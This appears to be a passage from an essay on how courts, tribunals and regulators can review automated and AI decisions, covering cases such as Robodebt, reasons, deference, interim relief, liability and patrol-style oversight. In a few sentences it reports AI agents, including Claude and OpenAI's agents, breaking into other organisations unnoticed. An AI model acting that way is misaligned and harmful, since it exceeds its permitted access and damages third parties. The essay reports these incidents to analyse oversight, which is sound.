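Accident investigation suits AI agents fairly well because the agents leave detailed records of their actions. Courts, tribunals and regulators have other strengths, but each strength depends on an assumption that holds for only some automated systems, for example that somebody had reasons for the decision under review or that reversing it repairs the harm.

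The table applies the eight questions to the main reviewer in each case.

| Case and reviewer | Person learns of it? | Can start a review? | Reviewer sees the evidence? | Independent and competent? | How hard a look? | Can change the result? | In time? | System changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, tribunal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Decides afresh | Yes | Late for many | Only after a lawsuit |
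| South African grant, appeal tribunal | Yes | Yes, online | Nothing new | Minister picks members | Original application only | Yes, but rarely does | No | Court order on hold |
| Mr D's visa, department | Yes | Yes | Yes, on file | Neither shown | Formalities only | Yes | After two months | Promised |
| Aged care, internal reviewer | Level, not reasons | Within 28 days | Yes, on paper | Internal | Perhaps only the answers | Within the Rules | Up to 90 days | Under study |
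| Medicare Advantage, insurer then outsider | Yes | Yes, few do | Yes | Outsider is independent | Unclear | Yes | Days, sometimes too late | Little sign |
| EU social media, dispute bodies | Yes | Yes, free | Often not | Independent | Full, if they see the post | No | About two months | No known example |
| Credit scores, EU courts | Refusal, not cause | By complaint or lawsuit | Court can demand it | Independent | Legality | Explanation only | Years | Unclear |
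| Uber, appeal court | Yes, few reasons | By lawsuit | Partly | Independent | Tested the human check | Explanation only | Years | Yes, cause unclear |
| Share trades, exchange officer | Yes | Through a member firm | Yes | Expert, not a party | Mostly price | Yes | About an hour | Not through the officer |
| OpenAI's agents, METR | Victim noticed | Only by invitation | Partly | Competent, dependent on access | Deep but narrow | No | No | Company's own fixes |

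Reviewers did worst on the last question. Most reviewers who could change a result had no authority over the software, and when a system did change, it was usually because a court, a regulator or politicians had pushed for it. The exchange officer does well on most of the other questions, largely because comparing two prices is easy.

### Independence and access to the record

Independent review works only if there are few enough cases for outsiders to hear. Judicial review in England easily meets this condition. Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009), in *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, counted about five challenges a year for each of 149 large local authorities. Users of online platforms in the EU, however, file about 226,000 complaints a day. When there are too many cases, people are usually required to try a cheaper procedure first. In a 2017 case described by De Gregorio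 and Demková, the EU's Court of Justice let Slovakia require people with data protection complaints to go to an administrative authority before going to court. But few cases then reach an outsider unless they are forwarded automatically, as they are in Medicare Advantage.

AI reviewers could handle the volume, but working for a separate organisation would not be enough to make them independent. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals probably failed because they worked for the organisation they were checking. An AI reviewer from another company can still fail if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. An agency could measure how often this happens beforehand by testing both systems on cases with known answers. The Canadian Judicial Council tells judges in its guidelines not to delegate decisions to a computer program, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. But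 a judge who follows that rule and reads only an AI's summary of a long file has a related problem, because the judge still depends on the AI to include everything that matters.

A reviewing court usually works from the file, so the file must contain whatever decided the case. Software can meet this condition better than people do, because an agent's transcript can record every command it ran, while an official may not write down their doubts. Obtaining the record is the harder problem. When a learned model made the decision, a court may be unable to examine all the relevant facts unless an expert can rerun the same version of the model on corrected data. Organisations would therefore have to keep old versions of their models, along with the inputs. Canada already requires most federal departments to document their automated decisions.

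### Reasons

A duty to give reasons assumes that someone had reasons for the decision. In a rule-based system, the rule is the reason, and officials can disclose it. Anyone who had seen Robodebt's formula could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic. A learned model turns data into a score through many weights, which nobody chose for a reason that a claimant could dispute. A language model can write a fluent justification, but that justification may have little to do with what produced the result.

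Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each decision. Organisations would publish stable principles on what the system should and should not do, send short letters in plain language when much is at stake, and offer a predictable way to get a decision reconsidered. These substitutes seem adequate for ranking search results. They would not help the man with someone else's debt on his credit file, who needs to see the data held about him. When an organisation cannot say why it refused a particular person, a human reviewer should decide the case from the underlying evidence, without treating the score as a reason.

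Existing law may already push public bodies in that direction. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* goes through the main grounds for judicial review in the UK. A decision could be irrational if it relied on a fact that an AI had invented, and procedurally unfair if the regulator couldn't explain the result. A public body might also unlawfully give up its discretion by relying too heavily on an algorithm. These are the firm's predictions about future cases, but they apply familiar rules and seem plausible.

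### How hard a court looks

Merits review is the best standard for correcting individual errors, because the tribunal can hear new evidence and does not have to defer to the first decision. It requires enough time for each case and a way to judge whether a decision is correct without relying on the software. Australian aged care may have no such independent way to judge decisions.

American courts reviewing an agency's policy choices take what lawyers call a "hard look". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was about a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The highway safety agency dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to install mostly belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court found that the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. Under the test it applied, an agency acts arbitrarily if it:

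- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

The agency must defend its choice with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones in court.

This test fits the decision to adopt a system much better than it fits the system's individual outputs. Agencies rarely adopt new software, and the people who choose it can record the tests they ran and the alternatives they rejected. Robodebt would have had trouble meeting the second item on the list, since officials adopted averaging for a population in which irregular earnings were common. One weakness of a hard look is that an agency can learn to write a long and careful justification for a system it has already decided to buy. The software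 may also change after the court has approved it.

Canada's Supreme Court set out a different approach in *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign government employees. The court held that judges should normally start from the official's reasons and ask whether they are coherent and whether the facts and the law justify them. The more a decision affects someone's life, the better the reasons must be. The court found the official's decision unreasonable because she had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only children whose parents had diplomatic privileges.

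A bare score contains no reasoning for a judge to follow, so on this approach it should fail review whenever the law requires reasons. According to Mondaq, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to tell people beforehand that they will use an automated system, and to explain afterwards how and why they reached the decision. The directive is policy, not law, but a department that ignores it may find its decision harder to defend as reasonable. But if departments have a language model write the explanations, a judge who reads one coherent letter at a time could approve thousands of decisions by a tool that is wrong about a whole group of people.

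Both tests apply to public bodies, so Uber's drivers had to rely on data protection law and UnitedHealth's patients on a contract. The Amsterdam court still applied hard look review in effect, because it required proof that employees had influenced the decisions.

### What deference to a model would mean

Judges defer to agencies partly because agencies know their field. If that knowledge is a model's output, a judge could defer to the agency staff's judgement that the model is suitable, or to the model's measured accuracy.

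Courts have refused the first kind of deference when the agency's staff had not done the work. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the US environmental agency had used a laboratory test to predict how much poison would leak from treated industrial waste. It kept using the test after learning that far more was leaking from a real landfill, and a federal appeals court rejected the resulting rule. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the prison service had used psychological risk assessments on a Métis prisoner despite long-standing doubts about whether they worked for Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court declared that the service had broken its duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. In both cases the judges asked whether the agency had checked the tool against reality for the use in question, and they did not need to understand the tool in detail to do so.

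Measured accuracy is a poor reason for deference because appeals are not a random sample. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 95% right. If people contest half of the 50 wrong decisions and 2% of the 950 correct ones, the reviewer receives 25 wrong decisions and 19 correct ones:

share of contested decisions that are wrong = 25 ÷ (25 + 19) = 57%

A judge who presumed the model correct because of its 95% record would probably be wrong. The organisation should have to show how well the model does on cases like the one in dispute. Without that evidence, the judge has no grounds for deferring to the model as an expert.

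### Interim relief

An order that holds back a decision during review presupposes that some of the harm is still to come, and a judge has to weigh the risk of two mistakes. The American judge Richard Posner put this into a formula in a 1986 case. A court should grant the order if:

P × H > (1 − P) × C

*P* is the probability that the person challenging the decision will win, *H* is the irreparable harm to her if she wins too late, and *C* is the irreparable harm to the other side if it was right.

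The overturn rate is roughly the right figure for *P*, because only people who appeal would get the relief. In Medicare Advantage the rate was 80.7%, so paying for care during the appeal makes sense if the harm to the patient is more than about a quarter of the insurer's loss. For suspended social media accounts, where the Appeals Centre overturned 35% of the decisions it could examine, the harm to the user would have to be nearly twice the platform's loss. These thresholds would rise, because more people with weak cases would appeal if they got payment or access in the meantime.

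Suspending a decision helps less against a refusal than against a sanction. A debtor keeps her money if a court suspends the debt, but an applicant refused a grant still has no money after the refusal is suspended. German administrative law reflects this difference. Challenging an order that imposes a burden generally suspends it, with many exceptions, while someone refused a benefit usually has to ask a court for a provisional order to pay. The South African applicants would have needed a provisional order of this kind.

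A judge cannot act in time to stop an AI agent that completes a break-in within minutes. The nearest equivalent to a judge's order is a delay built into the software, which makes the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. Stock exchanges similarly pause trading when prices reach a set limit.

### Binding orders and precedent

English judges control public bodies with mild remedies. The usual one, Platt and colleagues explain, is a declaration that the authority acted unlawfully, which the judge trusts it to respect. Claimants get no compensation merely because an authority exceeded its powers, and judges do not appoint monitors to supervise compliance, though American courts sometimes do. These remedies depend on the organisation wanting to obey the law. Meta's response to dispute bodies suggests that such willingness cannot be assumed when rulings are only advisory.

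Even a willing organisation may not know how to make a learned model comply. Engineers can fix a rule-based program by deleting the faulty line, but no single line in a learned model controls, say, how it treats Slovak. A regulator can avoid this difficulty by banning the use. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The company also had to delete algorithms it had developed from the system's images. Such a ban gives strong control without requiring anyone to understand the model, but this one did not compensate the customers.

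Precedent depends on later decision-makers reading the ruling and on the rule staying the same. When software makes the decisions, someone has to translate the ruling into code, but the change then applies to every later case at once. The organisation can also rerun its stored cases to find everyone harmed by the same error. Ordinary precedent does not identify people who lost earlier and never sued. Courts could use reruns much more by ordering one whenever they find a fault in a program.

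A finding about one version of a learned model may not hold for the next. Abiri wants organisations to publish stable logs of changes, and wants remedies to correct the rules as well as the outcomes. A later claimant could at least use such a log to check whether the company still uses the version that a court ruled against.

### Liability afterwards or rules beforehand

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) examines when society should control a risk by making people pay for the harm they cause and when by setting safety rules in advance. Liability works well if the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after harm occurs. It works badly if the company could not pay for all the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

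The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters most for the smaller harms in these cases. Recall the marketplace that wrongly suspends 500 sellers a year because they changed banks. Suppose each loses €400 and a correction to the software costs €20,000. If only 5% of the sellers sue and win, then:

harm to sellers = 500 × €400 = €200,000

compensation the marketplace expects to pay = 0.05 × €200,000 = €10,000

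The correction would prevent ten times its cost in harm, but a marketplace operator concerned only with money won't make it. Most appeals give companies even less incentive to make corrections. For example, an insurer that loses an appeal generally has to pay only for care it should have covered anyway.

AI also makes it harder to know whom to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it or the user. A defendant's ability to pay matters more for the largest risks, because OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

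Knowledge is the one condition that seems to favour liability, because developers know more about their models than regulators do. But OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, and Anthropic at first misunderstood why its models had done so. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI's changing and unpredictable behaviour limits what assessing risks in advance can achieve, and that governments should focus more on remedies after harm. It discusses reforms that would make developers and deployers prove they were not responsible or, in some settings, make them pay without proof of fault.

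Those reforms would help more claims succeed, which addresses Shavell's point about escaping lawsuits but not his point about harm too large to pay for. Unpredictability also weakens liability, because a company cannot guard against a failure it has not imagined. The prospect of paying might still persuade it to test more or release less. Decisions about benefits and account suspensions cause many small losses and few lawsuits, so Shavell's conditions favour requirements in advance, such as testing the rule before using it.

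### Waiting for complaints or going to look

Most review starts with a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this "fire alarm" oversight and contrasted it with "police patrols", in which the overseer inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that relying on alarms was sensible, because affected people look for the problems and legislators spend less time on files with nothing wrong in them.

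Review that relies on people to raise the alarm works only if they know that something has harmed them and can do something about it. Most Medicare Advantage patients do not appeal, and the first three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

Automation also makes patrols cheaper for what they find. When an inspector finds a mistake by a human official, it may be one person's slip. A mistake by a rule-based program probably affects everyone in the same position. If a fault affects a share *f* of decisions, and an inspector who sees an affected file recognises the fault with probability *r*, then the chance of finding it in a random sample of *n* files is:

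chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − f × r)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of decisions, an inspector who checks a sample of 300 files has a 95% chance of finding at least one case if she always recognises the fault, and a 78% chance if she recognises it half the time. A sample of 300 works almost as well for 10 million decisions as for 100,000. But if the fault affects only one decision in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Rare faults therefore still need alarms, as do errors that do not show in the file, such as a missing letter from an applicant's bank.

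A patrol requires the power to enter without an invitation, which METR did not have. Some ombudsmen and data protection authorities can already open investigations themselves. There is some evidence that oversight of this general kind changes behaviour. *Congress in the Administrative State* found that agencies were 18.5% less likely to repeat an infraction if Congress had held a hearing on it. The comparison used otherwise similar infractions, but Congress chose which ones to examine and may have picked those that agencies were readiest to fix.

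### Do courts change how officials behave?

Borrowing from courts makes more sense if courts improve administration. Platt and colleagues tested this with data on judicial review claims against the 149 English authorities from 2002 to 2005. They measured quality by the government's rating of zero to four stars. Authorities with more challenges had lower ratings, after allowing for differences such as poverty, population and type of authority. But when the number of challenges rose, ratings seemed to improve slightly. The researchers cautiously concluded that litigation could drive improvement.

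The statistics give weaker support to this conclusion than it first appears. In their model, challenges contribute to an authority's underlying score as follows:

−0.0508 × challenges this year + 0.0316 × increase in challenges

If the increase is this year's number minus last year's, as it seems to be, the same expression becomes:

−0.0192 × challenges this year − 0.0316 × challenges last year

Suppose two authorities each faced ten legal challenges this year, but last year one faced ten and the other five. The model predicts a higher score for the second, which the researchers interpret as the effect of a sudden rise in litigation. But the second authority may simply have been better run all along. Among authorities with the same number of challenges last year, those with more this year have, if anything, slightly lower scores. The researchers themselves warn that some other factor could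 have raised both litigation and scores, and that critics doubt whether the scores measure quality.

Their 42 interviews, mostly with local officials, are more persuasive about how a ruling can help. Some officials welcomed judgments because the judgments settled what the law required. In 2003 a court held that the London borough of Hillingdon had to keep supporting young people who had arrived in Britain as unaccompanied child asylum seekers, until the age of 21 or longer if they stayed in education. One official said staff now knew their responsibilities. But local authorities said central government did not provide enough money. Many moved the young people into the correct legal category without giving them much more help, and some appear not to have responded at all. The ruling did prompt authorities to lobby for more funding.

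Earlier research was mostly sceptical. Simon Halliday studied homelessness decisions in three English authorities that had often faced judicial review, and found that officials still often decided unlawfully. Heavy workloads, tight budgets and suspicion of applicants weakened the effect of their legal knowledge. Software might do better, since workload and suspicion don't affect a corrected program. But the managers who decide whether to correct it also have tight budgets, and a company could add a "human review" box to its software as easily as an authority moved young people from one legal category to another.

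### When review makes a bad system look acceptable

An organisation can also imitate a court to protect a system it ought to abandon. Abiri argues that Meta's Oversight Board, which issues reasoned opinions like a court, may make Meta's moderation of speech more acceptable but cannot justify Meta's power over so much of it. The same objection applies to governments. South Africa's Treasury defended error-prone bank checks partly by pointing to an appeal process that did not allow new evidence.

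Treating people courteously may reduce the number of complaints. Research that Abiri cites shows that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains itself, seems neutral and lets them have their say. This is welcome if the decision is right, but someone who receives a courteous letter about a wrong decision may not appeal, and the fault in the software then takes longer to find.

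Abiri insists on a real second look by an impartial reviewer with access to the system, along with published deadlines and remedies that change the rule as well as the result. These are good requirements, but he defines legitimacy as the public's belief that power is rightful, and a skilful imitation of review could produce that belief too. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions would be harder to fake.

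Abolishing weak reviews would leave people worse off while the system kept running. Deanna Amato's lawsuit ended Robodebt, and a court found the South African appeal too narrow. Those courts could declare the whole scheme or rule unlawful, which the Oversight Board cannot do to Meta. A court asked to approve an automated system should therefore give no credit for an appeals process until the organisation has measured how many errors get past it.
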